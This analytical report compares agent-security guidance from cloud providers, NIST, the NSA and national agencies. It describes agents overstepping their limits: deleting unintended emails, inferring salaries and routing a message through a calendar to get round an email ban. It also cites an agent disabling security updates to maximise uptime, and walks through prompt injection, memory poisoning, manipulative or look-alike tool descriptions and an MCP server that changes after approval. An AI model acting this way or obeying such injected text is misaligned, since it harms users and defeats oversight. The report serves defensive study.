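| Sending an email | Nothing; a correction is possible | The recipient's knowledge of the contents |
| Disclosing data | Nothing; new passwords can replace leaked ones | The secrecy of everything else |

Whether an agent is read-only is therefore a poor guide to whether its actions can be reversed. The read-only email summariser described earlier makes no changes that need rolling back, but its leak can't be undone.

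The first row shows a gap in the logging advice. The company needs the old value to restore a price, but a record of the tool call contains only the new one. None of the three texts lists the old value among the things to record. A database may keep it anyway, but many other tools do not.

A company can make some permanent actions reversible by delaying them. The mail system could hold an agent's messages for ten minutes, and a delete command could move files to a folder that empties after 30 days. These delays give the company some time to detect a harmful action through monitoring and undo it. The company has to prevent an agent from disclosing data through a web address, because the data leaves with the request and there is no such delay.

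Anthropic suggests that agents flag actions that are hard to undo, and notes that tool descriptions can include this warning. It adds that the model often lacks the context that makes an action consequential. Deleting a folder of test files may look the same in the tool call as deleting the only copy of the accounts. The people who set up the system know the difference, so they are better placed to write the warnings.

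A fail-safe default determines what happens when something goes wrong and nobody is there to choose. The agencies recommend that agents stop and ask a person when they are uncertain. They also recommend graceful degradation, meaning that an agent keeps some functions when others fail. For example, the invoice agent could lose the ability to send email but continue preparing drafts.

Stopping an agent is not always safe. If monitoring pauses the patching agent halfway through, some servers may run the new software and others the old, and the two may not work together. The agent's developer would have to define safe stopping points, such as after each complete group of servers. The developer should also decide what the agent does if the log fails. Refusing to act without a working log is the cautious choice for payments, but it lets an attacker who can disable the log stop the payments too.

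### Retention, format and response time

Google, AWS and the six agencies do not specify a retention period, a common log format or a maximum response time. They wrote for many kinds of organisations, and a single number might have suited few of them, but they also do not help a company choose its own.

Memory poisoning shows why log retention matters. Anthropic explains that when an agent acts on a corrupted memory, the defences have missed the attack because they checked the malicious content long before. If a malicious email arrives in March and leads to a fraudulent payment in July, a company that deletes logs after 90 days will have a record of the payment but not of the email. However, keeping everything for years would increase the harm from a stolen log. One compromise is to delete the full text early but keep a short entry for each action and the source of each stored memory for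 longer.

Díaz and colleagues call for standardised interfaces that describe what each action does, but do not propose a standard. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that Partnership on AI, Splunk and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology all told NIST that standards for logging and observability are underdeveloped. Elastic proposed a security operations centre for agents that would isolate a suspicious agent and reverse its changes before they spread. Splunk and Elastic sell monitoring software, though Partnership on AI and the Center do not. A March 2026 NIST report on monitoring AI systems after deployment also records repeated calls for more guidance, including on incident monitoring.

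Robert Saul, who manages the AWS team that helps customers with incidents, wrote that organisations are deploying AI faster than they are updating their incident response plans. NIST (2026) printed his abstract in the programme for a May 2026 workshop.

### When an authorised agent causes harm

A response plan starts when somebody declares an incident, so the definition of an incident affects which alarms reach the response team. Anthropic argued in its reply to NIST that the usual US definition doesn't fit agents. That definition comes from the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA), and NIST applies it in SP 800-61, its guide to incident response. Anthropic focused on two of the definition's tests: that an event jeopardises confidentiality, integrity or availability, and that it does so "without lawful authority".

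Anthropic gives three examples in which it thinks neither test fits. One is the agent that worked out salaries from documents it was allowed to read, and another is the calendar message. In the third, a user asks an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a certain person. The user means only emails that fit both descriptions, but the agent deletes every email that fits either. If there were 600 emails from that month and 200 from that person, with 20 in both groups, the agent would delete 780 instead of 20.

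The examples support Anthropic's argument unevenly.

| Example | Confidentiality, integrity or availability at risk? | Without lawful authority? |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted emails | Yes, 760 emails that the user wanted are gone | Probably not, because the user asked for a deletion |
| Calendar message | Only if the message was confidential or did damage | Debatable, because the agent had access to the calendar but not to email |
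| Salaries | Not in the technical sense, according to Anthropic | Debatable, because the agent was barred from the HR system |

The test of authority is the more difficult of the two, and Anthropic says only that such an agent is "arguably" acting with lawful authority. An employee who uses valid access for a forbidden purpose can exceed his authority, and a company could apply the same reasoning to its agent.

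The second part of FISMA's definition, which Anthropic does not discuss, covers violations of security policies and acceptable use policies. A company that had banned agents from sending messages through the calendar could treat the calendar message as an incident under this part. But agents find routes that nobody thought to ban, so the second part covers only some of the cases that the first part misses.

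Anthropic's evidence about NIST's guidance is stronger. All seven examples of incidents in SP 800-61 begin with "an attacker", and the detection advice covers signs such as stolen credentials and unusual network traffic. Anthropic also points out that NIST listed misaligned goals as a risk in an April 2024 draft of its generative AI profile, then removed the passage from the final version.

Anthropic describes these failures as cases in which "nothing malfunctioned", but as a model developer it has an interest in how people describe them. A customer whose agent got around a ban on email might well say the product malfunctioned. The description could affect who pays for the damage and which team investigates.

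Wallsten and Oh Lam mention Microsoft's similar complaint in half a sentence, without its reasons, so their summary doesn't show that Microsoft shares Anthropic's argument.

NIST has started to respond. At the May workshop, Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed two categories of incident in *AI Incident Management*. An AI cybersecurity incident is an attack on an AI system, and its working definition keeps the words "without lawful authority". In an AI-induced incident, the development, use or malfunction of an AI system caused harm. The examples include specification gaming, so the agent that disables security updates to maximise uptime would count as AI-induced.

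The second category answers much of Anthropic's objection, since it applies whether or not the agent had permission. But its planned scope may be too narrow for ordinary companies. Raunak and Cihon want the recommendations to concentrate on harm to national security and public safety, which deleting 760 emails would rarely cause. An update to SP 800-61 may not cover such incidents either. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, lists the roles AI can play in an incident: a target, a deceiver, or a tool that makes an attacker or defender more effective. None of these roles covers an agent that harms its own user by mistake.

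Incidents that involve no attacker may be common. Brennen (2026), in *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, reports an analysis of 169 AI incidents from 1988 to 2021, of which 95% involved no attacker. These incidents were reported in the media and predate today's agents, so the share could be quite different now. But a definition of "incident" that required an attacker would have excluded nearly all of them.

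A company can write its own broader definition of "incident" without waiting for NIST. The six agencies already count it as an incident when a guardrail stops an agent or a reviewer rejects its action, and they recommend looking at the high-risk cases first. Under that approach, the company would investigate an agent's attempt to send out the customer list even if a rule had blocked it.

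## Secure development, retesting and third-party components

After blocking an agent's attempt to send out the customer list, a company still has to fix the cause and check that the fix worked. AWS covers this work in the first of its four principles, which applies secure development practices to every part of an agent system. For the ordinary software, including databases, interfaces and the code that coordinates the agent's steps, AWS recommends established methods such as code review, scans for vulnerable libraries and threat modelling. The AI parts, including the model, the prompt templates and the software that retrieves documents, need the same care as well as tests of behaviour, simulated attacks and continuous monitoring.

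AWS's second principle is that traditional security controls still apply in full. The NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes a case that supports this. Users connected agents to GitHub, a site where developers store code, through a tool that had access to all their private and public code. A malicious or compromised tool could copy private code to a public page. Separate permissions for each project, a control much older than AI agents, would have limited the damage.

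The bodies differ on how well existing security methods work for agents. AWS sees no need for a new security paradigm, while the NSA writes that agents bring risks that established defences do not adequately address. In NIST's overview of the replies to its request, Riggs and colleagues report wide agreement that security fundamentals remain relevant but need adapting.

In their joint guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners tell organisations to include only components that the owner "fully understands". This old rule clearly needs adapting, because nobody fully understands an LLM and the agencies themselves call agents' decision-making opaque. A company can more realistically aim to know what each component can access and do.

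### Why a passed test proves less for a model

Developers use regression tests to check that a change has not broken something that used to work. With ordinary software, a test that passes once will usually pass again under the same conditions, but a model may act differently on the same input, so AWS calls regression testing "necessary but not sufficient" for AI components.

Suppose, as an illustration, that the invoice agent attaches the wrong file in 1% of runs. The chance that 100 independent tests all miss this is

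0.99^100 ≈ 0.37, or 37%.

By the 3/*n* formula given earlier, the company would need about 300 tests for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once.

Repairs are hard to confirm because of the same arithmetic. If a developer edits the prompt to stop the wrong attachments and the edit has no effect, there is still a 37% chance that 100 new tests will all pass. Comparing failure rates over many more runs before and after the edit would give better evidence.

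The calculation also assumes that each test has the same chance of revealing the fault. If the agent fails only when an email contains two invoices, testers could run an email with one invoice 10,000 times without finding the fault. They need varied inputs as well as repetition. They should also check what the agent does, such as whom it emails and what it attaches, because the wording of a correct reply can change from run to run.

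### Which changes call for a new evaluation

AWS gives the clearest list of changes that can make old test results unreliable: model updates, revised prompts, new tools and new data sources. Díaz and colleagues at Google describe testing as continuous but do not list the changes that should trigger a retest.

| Change | AWS | Joint guidance | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model update | Automated tests after each update | Tests with different models | No trigger named |
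| Edited prompt | A reason to re-evaluate | Integrity checks on task definitions | Users should see how a shared prompt changes the agent |
| New tool | A reason to re-evaluate | Tests with different tools; approval of versions | Warning about deceptive or insecure tools |
| New data source | A reason to re-evaluate | Tests with different access, such as web search | No trigger named |
| No known change | Monitoring for drift; red teams | Continuous evaluation during development | Continuous assurance |

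A company could follow the joint guidance on varying models and tools by testing several combinations before launch, but it would only learn how the agent behaves with the models it tested. AWS's approach covers models that did not exist at launch. NIST asked how updating agents differs from updating other software but did not recommend a method.

None of these texts specifies how much testing a change requires. If a company tested 20 typical tasks 300 times each, retesting after each correction to a prompt would take 6,000 runs. It might reasonably run a smaller set after minor edits and the full set after adopting a new model or adding a tool that can move money. Small edits can have large effects, so the smaller set should include the tasks where a failure would do the most harm.

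A model provider or the operator of a remote tool can update its service without any change to the customer's code. The customer can ask for advance notice of updates or a fixed version, and can repeat some tests on a schedule in case neither is available.

### Components from outside

The models, plugins, tool servers and data sources in an agent's supply chain need different checks:

- A model can contain a backdoor that a review of the surrounding code would not reveal.
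- A plugin may run with the agent's own privileges, as in OpenClaw.
- A tool server may run on another company's machine, where the customer cannot inspect it.
- A data source can deliver hidden instructions even if its software is sound.

Customers often depend on the supplier for information about a model. NIST asked which documents model developers should pass on to companies that build agents, and whether some disclosures could create new vulnerabilities. A detailed account of a model's weaknesses would help customers choose safeguards, but it would also help attackers decide what to target.

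Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common message format that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. When the model calls a tool, client software turns the call into an MCP message, and an MCP server passes it to the tool. Citing Anthropic, TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol* lists ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot among the products that have adopted MCP.

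NSA (2026) released its advice on MCP on 20 May. Its main concern is that the protocol leaves much of its security to the people who implement it. Authorisation is optional, for example, and MCP cannot itself enforce a user's consent. Two products that support MCP can therefore offer very different levels of protection.

### Misleading tool descriptions

An agent often chooses between tools by reading descriptions that the tools' providers wrote. The joint guidance warns that persuasive descriptions can make this choice unreliable, and *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) provides some experimental support. It reports that some edits to a tool's description led GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B to use the tool up to ten times as often.

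In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) tested praise separately from checkable claims by having two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, choose between two tools. Adding several kinds of praise, such as "world-class" and "popular", raised a tool's share of choices by about 43 percentage points.

In some trials, the praised tool could not do the job. For example, one task involved a 300 MB file, but the praised tool only accepted files of up to 5 MB. The table shows how often GPT-5.4-nano chose the capable tool in four applications where a numerical limit mattered.

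| Format of the descriptions | Weaker tool praised | No praise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prose | 49% | 84% |
| Separate fields for capabilities and limits | 75% | 88% |

These results fit the joint guidance's advice to give tool descriptions a consistent format and avoid persuasive language. Removing the praise made more difference than changing the format. The model still chose the wrong tool in 12% of the trials where the descriptions contained neither praise nor prose, so it would be safer to have a program choose the tool by comparing the limit with the file size.

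Wang calls the main results provisional and made the comparison in the table after seeing the data. The models never chose a praised tool that covered the wrong region or language, so the problem may be largest when they have to compare numbers. In an earlier, less controlled test, all five models favoured sales text to some degree. A warning in the prompt that some tools came from commercial partners clearly changed only one model's choices. Correcting the descriptions before the agent reads them is therefore better than telling the agent to ignore the praise.

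Neutral wording would still leave a bias from the order of the tools. When the two descriptions were identical, the small models chose the first tool about 72 percentage points more often than the second. Wang suggests randomising the order, a step the joint guidance does not mention.

### Look-alike tools and tools that change

An attacker can also copy a genuine tool's description. *ETDI* (2025), a paper on securing MCP tools, describes an attacker who publishes a tool called "SecureDocs Scanner" with the same name, description and input format as a genuine tool, and falsely lists the same provider. The user's software finds both, and neither the user nor the model can tell them apart. If either picks the copy, the attacker receives the documents.

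The agent's software can make the same mistake without involving the model. The NSA describes systems that look up a tool by name in both public registries and local files. If an attacker's tool has the same name as a legitimate one, the system may load the attacker's. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a survey of MCP threats and defences, adds that an attacker can imitate a server's name, so that every request meant for the real server goes to the attacker.

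Approval can also become out of date. In a demonstration reported by the NSA, researchers connected an agent to a trusted WhatsApp tool and a malicious MCP server. The server presented a harmless description during installation, then replaced it with a hostile one after its second use. The new description led the agent to expose the user's WhatsApp messages, although the WhatsApp tool was genuine. A reviewer who checked both tools' descriptions at installation would have found nothing wrong.

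The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend a trusted registry of outside components and a regularly verified allow list of tools and versions. They also refer buyers to US guidance on the software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the components in a product. The table shows how these remedies apply to the two attacks.

| Remedy | Copied document scanner | Server that changes after approval |
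|---|---|---|
| Approved list | Blocks it, if the list identifies the source as well as the name | Allows it, because it is on the list |
| Verified versions | Blocks an unapproved copy | Helps if the company runs the server itself |
| Component inventory | Shows which systems installed it | Shows which agents connect to it |
| Neutral description | No help, since the copy reads like the original | Removes the hostile text, if the agent sees only the approved wording |

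A version number offers little protection when someone else runs the server, because the operator can change the server's behaviour without changing the number. The NSA advises organisations to run MCP servers locally where possible and list them in an internal registry. An organisation that runs its own server can test updates and decide when to install them. It also becomes responsible for maintaining the server, which matters because many popular MCP servers no longer have active maintainers.

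A registry's trustworthiness also depends on the people who can add to it. *Securing GenAI Multi-Agent Systems Against Tool Squatting* (2025) lists administrators who register fake tools as possible attackers. Requiring a second person to approve each new entry would make this attack harder.

The NSA recommends recording the version and patch history of every MCP component. When a flaw becomes public, a company with current records could look up which machines have a vulnerable version. For example, MCP Inspector, a program for testing MCP servers, had a flaw that let attackers run their own code until version 0.14.1 fixed it. The NSA also advises regular network scans, since an employee may have installed a server that isn't in the records.

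### How Google and the six agencies test agents

Díaz and colleagues combine several testing methods. Regression tests check that earlier fixes still work. In variant analysis, testers change a known attack to see whether the defence still stops it. Red teams simulate attacks, and outside researchers look for weaknesses that Google's staff have missed.

The refund agent described earlier shows why variant analysis is useful. A regression test that repeated a phrase on the gateway's list would always pass, but a tester who tried a few rewordings would soon find one that the list misses.

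The joint guidance also recommends red teams, but focuses more on test conditions. The agencies want developers to vary the agent's autonomy, tools and access, and whether other agents are present. For the invoice agent, one test could let it only draft replies, a second could require approval before sending, and a third could let it send alone. The second test might go well only because the reviewer caught mistakes, which the third would expose. The agencies also suggest collecting several responses to the same prompt and examining the best one, since a single attempt may not show what a model can do.

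Shostack + Friends' *Google's approach to AI Agents*, a review by a threat modelling firm, criticises Google's paper for not making clear who should run which tests. A company that buys an agent could assume the supplier has tested it, while the supplier assumes the customer will test it with the customer's own tools. The joint guidance is somewhat clearer because it directs its testing advice mainly to developers and vendors. But only the deploying company knows the final combination of data, tools and permissions, so it has to test that combination itself or give the supplier access to a realistic copy.

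The agencies' warning that reliable validation is "nearly impossible" applies to all these methods. The agencies recommend building test sets for new domains and realistic working conditions, and sharing the results. Princeton University researchers have asked NIST to make reliability a separate evaluation goal alongside capability in its draft guidance AI 800-2.

If companies treat passes and failures differently, they can reconcile the warning with the agencies' advice to use continuous evaluation when deciding how much autonomy to allow. If an agent deletes the wrong records in a test, the company has good reason to restrict it, even if the test was unrealistic in some ways. Passing the same test is a much weaker reason to give the agent more autonomy.

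### Hazard analysis of the whole system

Tests of separate components can also miss failures that arise between them. The agencies therefore recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that safety engineers use in fields such as aviation. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) and *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describe its four steps:

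1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards, which are states of the system that can lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what gives each command and what feedback comes back.
3. Identify when each command would be unsafe.
4. Work out how each unsafe command could come about.

The patching agent updates a company's servers at night. The loss to prevent is customers being unable to use the service, and the hazard is having too few working servers. One of the agent's commands takes a server out of service to update it. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) gives four ways a command can be unsafe, and the examples here apply them to the agent.

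| How the command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent does not give it | The agent updates a server that customers are using, and the server crashes |
| The agent gives it when it causes a hazard | The agent takes the last working server out of service |
| Wrong time or order | The agent takes out the second server before the first is working again |
| Wrong duration | The agent leaves a server out after its update, and the others become overloaded |

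The fourth step is to look for causes. In the third case, the monitoring software might report that the first server is "up" because the machine has power, although the service it provides to customers has not started. The agent therefore moves on to the second server. Customers lose the service even though the update is genuine, the monitor correctly reports what it measures, and the agent follows its instructions.

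Neither a prompt injection test nor a separate test of the monitor would find this fault. The analysis suggests that the agent should not be allowed to take another server out of service until the previous one has answered a test request from outside. A policy engine could enforce this rule. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a similar combination, using STPA to find hazards and enforced rules on data flow to prevent them.

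The agencies also recommend a version of STPA for security and a related method, Causal Analysis using System Theory (CAST), for investigating incidents. They give no evidence that either method reduces harm from agents. Analysts using STPA rely on their own knowledge of the system, so they can still overlook a connection or imagine too few ways for it to fail.

STPA also takes a lot of work, and *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) identifies cost as the main limit on its use. Engineers have begun to use LLMs to speed it up, but an LLM can also overlook a hazard, so the paper applies STPA to the AI tool that performs the analysis. A small company could reduce the work by analysing only the commands that can cause serious or irreversible harm, such as payments and deletions.

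## Legal standing of the guidance and who is responsible

None of the texts compared here is a law or regulation, and ignoring one is not an offence. For example, a company that finds hazard analysis too expensive can leave it out, because the six agencies only recommend it. Existing laws, such as those on data protection, still apply to what an agent does. A company can also become bound by the advice, usually because a customer writes it into a contract.

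### What force each text has

A document's wording doesn't reliably show its legal force. AWS writes in a blog post that organisations "must" secure their existing software, while the agencies mostly write "should". But AWS can't oblige anyone through a blog post, and its customers' only obligations to it are those in their contracts.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners end the joint guidance with a disclaimer. They describe the material as general, warn readers not to treat it as legal advice, and accept no liability for losses from relying on it. They also don't promise that a regulator or court will be more lenient with a company that followed every recommendation and still had a customer data breach.

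NIST published CAISI's request for information as a notice in the Federal Register. A US agency that wants to impose a binding rule normally has to publish a proposal, invite comments and then issue a final version. The request is a less formal step and need not lead to a rule.

| Text | Form | Who has to follow it | How it could still bind a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, AWS and Microsoft papers | Company advice | Nobody | The company repeats a promise in a contract |
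| Joint guidance | Voluntary government guidance | Nobody | A buyer, insurer or regulator adopts it |
| Singapore's framework | Voluntary government framework | Nobody | A buyer, insurer or regulator adopts it |
| NIST request | Notice with questions | Nobody | It can't, but later guidelines could |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | European standard | Nobody by default | A law or contract refers to it |

The standard in the last row comes from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). The six agencies list it as further reading, alongside the UK government's code of practice on AI cyber security. According to its title, it sets baseline requirements for "AI Models and Systems", a phrase broad enough to include agents, though it doesn't mention them. The agencies base none of their recommendations on it and describe the standards relevant to agents as immature. If a supplier says its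 agent conforms to the standard, the buyer should ask which requirements cover tool calls, permissions and human approval.

### How advice becomes a requirement

Wallsten and Oh Lam write that "voluntary frameworks rarely stay voluntary in effect". They expect a NIST standard for agents to be used in federal purchasing rules, insurers' criteria and negligence cases. To that list, the law firm Pillsbury adds companies' checks on their suppliers and, possibly, the expectations of supervisors in regulated industries. These are predictions, and Wallsten and Oh Lam cite no contract or judgment about an agent, but there are examples from older areas of security and safety.

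NIST can't order private companies to follow SP 800-171, its publication on protecting sensitive government information held outside government systems, but US defence contracts require contractors who hold such information to comply. A hospital buying an invoice agent could make the joint guidance binding on its supplier in the same way. The guidance's licence lets anyone copy the text if they credit the source, so the hospital could paste recommendations into its tender. A supplier who signed the resulting contract and then let several agents share one key would be in breach, even though the guidance itself is voluntary.

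Some recommendations would make better contract terms than others, because an auditor has to be able to check them.

| Recommendation in the joint guidance | How an auditor could check it | What the contract would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse any agent that is not in the registry | Start an unlisted agent and see whether it gets access | Nothing |
| Give isolated agents no write access to logs | Try to edit an entry from the agent's account | Which logs the rule covers |
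| Use agents only for low-risk tasks | Compare the agent's tasks with a list | A definition of "low-risk" |
| Define legal accountability in policies | Read the policies | Who bears which losses |

Insurers can impose requirements through their application forms. In 2022, Travelers asked a US court to cancel a cyber policy, alleging that its customer, International Control Services, had misstated its use of multi-factor authentication. The two companies then agreed to cancel the policy. If an insurer asked whether every agent has its own identity, a false answer could give it similar grounds to dispute a claim.

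In a negligence claim, the injured party has to show, among other things, that the company did not take reasonable care. Published advice can be evidence of what reasonable care involves. If a company runs an agent under an employee's login and an attacker uses the agent to steal a client's records, the client could point out that agencies of five countries had told organisations to give each agent its own identity.

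The firm might reply that its competitors used shared logins too, but a US court would not have to accept this. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an appeals court held tugboat owners liable for having no working radios to receive storm warnings, even though most owners did not supply them. By the same reasoning, following the advice helps a company's defence but may not be enough if the company knew of a danger that the advice didn't cover.

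Some legal commentary overstates how far this process has gone. A NIST programme launched in February 2026 created no regulatory obligation, but Mondaq's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* describes it as the moment when agent risk became a "regulatory compliance obligation". The same article later says, more accurately, that NIST's guidance may become a de facto standard without being legally binding.

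### The replies to NIST's request

A NIST guideline could end up in contracts and court cases, so companies had good reason to tell CAISI what they wanted it to contain. The most common request among the more than 80 substantive replies was for NIST to extend its existing frameworks. Microsoft, Amazon, Hitachi and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology all asked for agent-specific sections in texts such as the AI Risk Management Framework and SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls.

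The six agencies likewise argue in the joint guidance that organisations should manage AI systems within their existing security frameworks, because these systems run on ordinary software, hardware and networks. This also saves work. A bank that already reports on its controls under SP 800-53 could add a few for agents without starting a second set of paperwork. But it favours companies that already comply, because a new competitor has to meet the old requirements as well as the additions.

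Trade associations mostly asked for voluntary, risk-based guidance. CCIA (2026), which represents computer and communications companies, warns that "overly prescriptive or blanket" rules could hold back useful agents without making anyone safer. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, expects solving the deeper security problems to make the public and businesses more willing to use agents.

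Both positions allow for practical help that restricts nobody. Cybersecurity Dive reports that groups including the Bank Policy Institute and the software association BSA asked NIST for several kinds of help, including reference implementations, which are working examples that others can copy, and a map from any new guidance to NIST's existing texts. A small company could copy an example of a policy engine more easily than it could interpret a general principle, and a company with a better design could ignore the example.

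NIST published its overview, AI 800-5, in May 2026. In it, Riggs and colleagues report wide agreement that agents bring new threats and that security concerns hinder adoption. Commenters wanted the government to explain how to implement controls, promote standards and help organisations share information.

The finding about adoption complicates AWS's argument that the rapid spread of agents confirms their benefits. Both can be true if companies readily use agents for simple jobs but hold back where a failure would be expensive. In that case, current adoption is weak evidence about whether the benefits outweigh the risks in harder jobs.

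The replies are not a representative survey. Most of the organisations that Wallsten and Oh Lam list are companies or trade associations, and many sell AI models, cloud services or security products. The list also includes several university groups and the California Privacy Protection Agency. Wide agreement among these commenters shows which measures NIST could introduce with little resistance from industry, but it is weaker evidence that those measures work.

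### What NIST has issued since

NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026, while the request was still open. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes three areas of work: supporting industry-led standards, encouraging open protocols that let agents work together, and researching agent security and identity. It refers to "voluntary guidelines", and NIST promised in its announcement that guidelines would follow "in the months ahead".

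| Date | Publication | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August 2025 | Concept paper on control overlays | Proposal |
| 8 January 2026 | Outline of an overlay for predictive AI | Discussion draft |
| 17 February 2026 | AI Agent Standards Initiative | Programme of work |
| May 2026 | AI 800-5, on the replies | Summary of other people's views |
| 27 October 2026 | Ten principles for agent identity | Blog post, with a practice guide to follow |
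| 9 November 2026 | SP 2400-102, on types of attack | Draft, open for comment until 18 December |

None of these is a final guideline on securing agents. The overlays come closest to what most commenters asked for, because they build on SP 800-53, which US federal agencies already have to select controls from. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of controls and extra guidance, made by adapting a standard baseline.

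In an outline for a January workshop, NIST (2026) showed how this would work. Its example is control AC-6, least privilege, which is already in the baseline for systems of moderate importance. The overlay for predictive AI, which makes forecasts from data, would keep the control and explain how to apply it. Organisations would work out the minimum access for models and data pipelines as well as for users. An overlay for agents could presumably do the same for tools and sub-agents.

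The work is behind schedule. NIST first hoped to publish a draft of one overlay early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025, but the January outline moved this to between April and June 2026. The outline put agents last in a series of five volumes, all due to be finished in 2027 if resources allowed. The project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, was last updated on 20 October 2026. It has the January outline but no full draft of any overlay, and it still lists single-agent and multi-agent systems as "proposed use cases".

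A finished overlay would not bind private companies either. NIST says organisations may borrow "as many – or as few – suggestions as apply". A federal agency, however, could make an overlay compulsory for its own systems and then require its suppliers to apply the same controls.

The November draft classifies attacks and defines terms for them. NIST (2026) says the draft focuses on attacks on agents and includes a new index of them. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), the aim is a common language that can inform later standards and practice guides. Companies could then use the same name for the same attack, which could make contracts and incident reports easier to compare. The draft also describes ways to reduce the harm from attacks, but it is a reference work and sets no requirements.

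NIST is also developing measurement tools. *Building Measurement Probes into Agentic AI Ecosystems* (2026), a set of slides from an April webinar, describes software that checks a research agent's report against its sources. The software checks whether the cited passage supports the claim, whether the agent left out important qualifications, and whether the evidence is strong enough for the conclusion. Auditors could use the results as a record of how the agent justified each statement. But an LLM makes these judgments and can get them wrong, and the checks measure accuracy, not resistance to attack.

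### How the texts divide the work

While NIST's guidelines remain unfinished, the joint guidance has the clearest division of duties, because each chapter on good practice names its main readers.

| Stage | Main readers | Other readers |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Developers | Vendors and operators, when they look for an agent |
| Development | Developers and vendors | Operators, when they choose an agent |
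| Deployment | Vendors and operators | Developers, so that their products support the practices |
| Operation | Vendors and operators | Developers, for the same reason |

Three of the four chapters address two groups without specifying which should carry out each practice. For example, the deployment chapter recommends safe default settings, which a vendor could choose before selling the product or an operator could set after buying it. Neither will do so if each expects the other to.

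One company can also have two roles. A retailer that builds a refund agent on a rented cloud platform is both the agent's developer and its operator, so all four chapters apply to the retailer. The platform's owner is presumably the vendor, even though it has never seen the finished agent.

Cloud providers write their guidance mostly for customers, although Google's is also for its own developers. In ordinary cloud computing, the provider usually secures the infrastructure and the customer is responsible for its own settings. This division is harder to apply to an agent, because a setting, the model's behaviour and a stranger's email may together cause the harm.

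### A customer's mistake in a provider's service

Suppose a company rents an agent service to answer suppliers' emails. The service includes a gateway that can restrict whom the agent emails and what it attaches. The administrator plans to set those restrictions later and meanwhile lets the agent send anything to anyone. She also leaves logging off, which is the default. A hidden instruction in an email then makes the agent send the full customer list to an attacker.

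The provider can argue that its gateway worked as designed and that the customer never set it to block anything, while the customer can argue that the service should not have let an agent send email without any rules. Both arguments are reasonable, and the recommendations settle only part of the dispute.

| What went wrong | Joint guidance | AWS's four principles | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
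| The gateway had no rules on email | Vendors and operators should use safe defaults | Organisations should set limits outside the agent | Whether the service should refuse to start without rules |
| Logging was off | Developers and vendors should build in logging by default | Observability should capture enough for an investigation | Who pays to store the logs and protects them |
| The model followed the hidden instruction | Developers and vendors should train and test against attacks | Organisations should not rely on the model for security | Whether the model's developer owes anything for the failure |
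| Nobody noticed the missing rules | Vendors and operators should assess security regularly | Evaluation should continue after launch | Whether the provider has to warn the customer |
| The customers on the list suffer losses | Organisations should assign responsibility for harm | No recommendation | Who compensates them |

The logging recommendation matters in practice for AWS because Bedrock's logs are off until the customer turns them on. AWS has a fair reason for this default, since some customers don't want to store private correspondence. AWS could respect that choice and still reduce the risk that customers forget to turn logging on by making the administrator select on or off before the agent starts.

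The agencies tell organisations to "clearly assign responsibility and accountability for errors", but not how to divide it between companies. That depends on the contract, and cloud contracts often limit what the provider has to pay. Suppose the limit is one year's fees, or $24,000, and the leak costs the customer $500,000. Even if the provider were entirely at fault, the customer would bear at least $476,000 of the loss unless the law overrode the limit. A customer negotiating a contract should compare the limit with the harm the agent could cause, which may have little to do with the price of the service.

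AWS's delegation chain would help investigators identify which user started the task and which agent sent the list, but it would not determine who is liable. The user may only have asked for an answer to an email, while the administrator left out the rules and the provider allowed her to.

The people on the customer list have no contract with the provider and no say in the settings. The joint guidance is for those who design, build and run agents, and gives people harmed by an agent no way to seek compensation. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that NIST's advice on agents that go out of control is dangerously inadequate for victims. For now, victims have to rely on general laws, such as those on data protection and negligence.

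### The providers' interest in the advice

Customers have more need of products that help them follow the advice when it leaves more to them, and AWS sells such products. Its post on the four principles lists five building blocks for a secure agent system: isolation of the agent's computer, identity, control of tools, observability and a secure place to run the model. For each one, the post describes a product that AWS already sells.

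AWS says its principles "aren't theoretical" because they reflect its experience of building and running agent services. That experience deserves some weight, because a company that runs agents for many customers sees failures that an outside researcher would not and has to deal with the consequences of bad advice. But readers have to take it on trust, because AWS's post describes no incidents, gives no failure rates, and doesn't compare customers who followed the principles with those who did not.

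The six agencies also recommend hard limits, so the case for deterministic controls doesn't depend on AWS's advice. But their agreement isn't evidence that AWS's gateway is better than a competitor's or than a few checks that a customer writes itself. Firecracker and Cedar are open source, so other companies can build on them, and a customer who adopts the design is less likely to depend on AWS.

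Small developers have another reason to worry about how NIST uses such advice. ACT, an association of app developers, warned NIST not to assume that everyone has the resources of a very large cloud company. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, no other commenter raised the effect on competition directly. For example, a required monitoring system that cost $200,000 a year to run would take 0.02% of revenue at a company with sales of $1 billion, but 10% at one with sales of $2 million.

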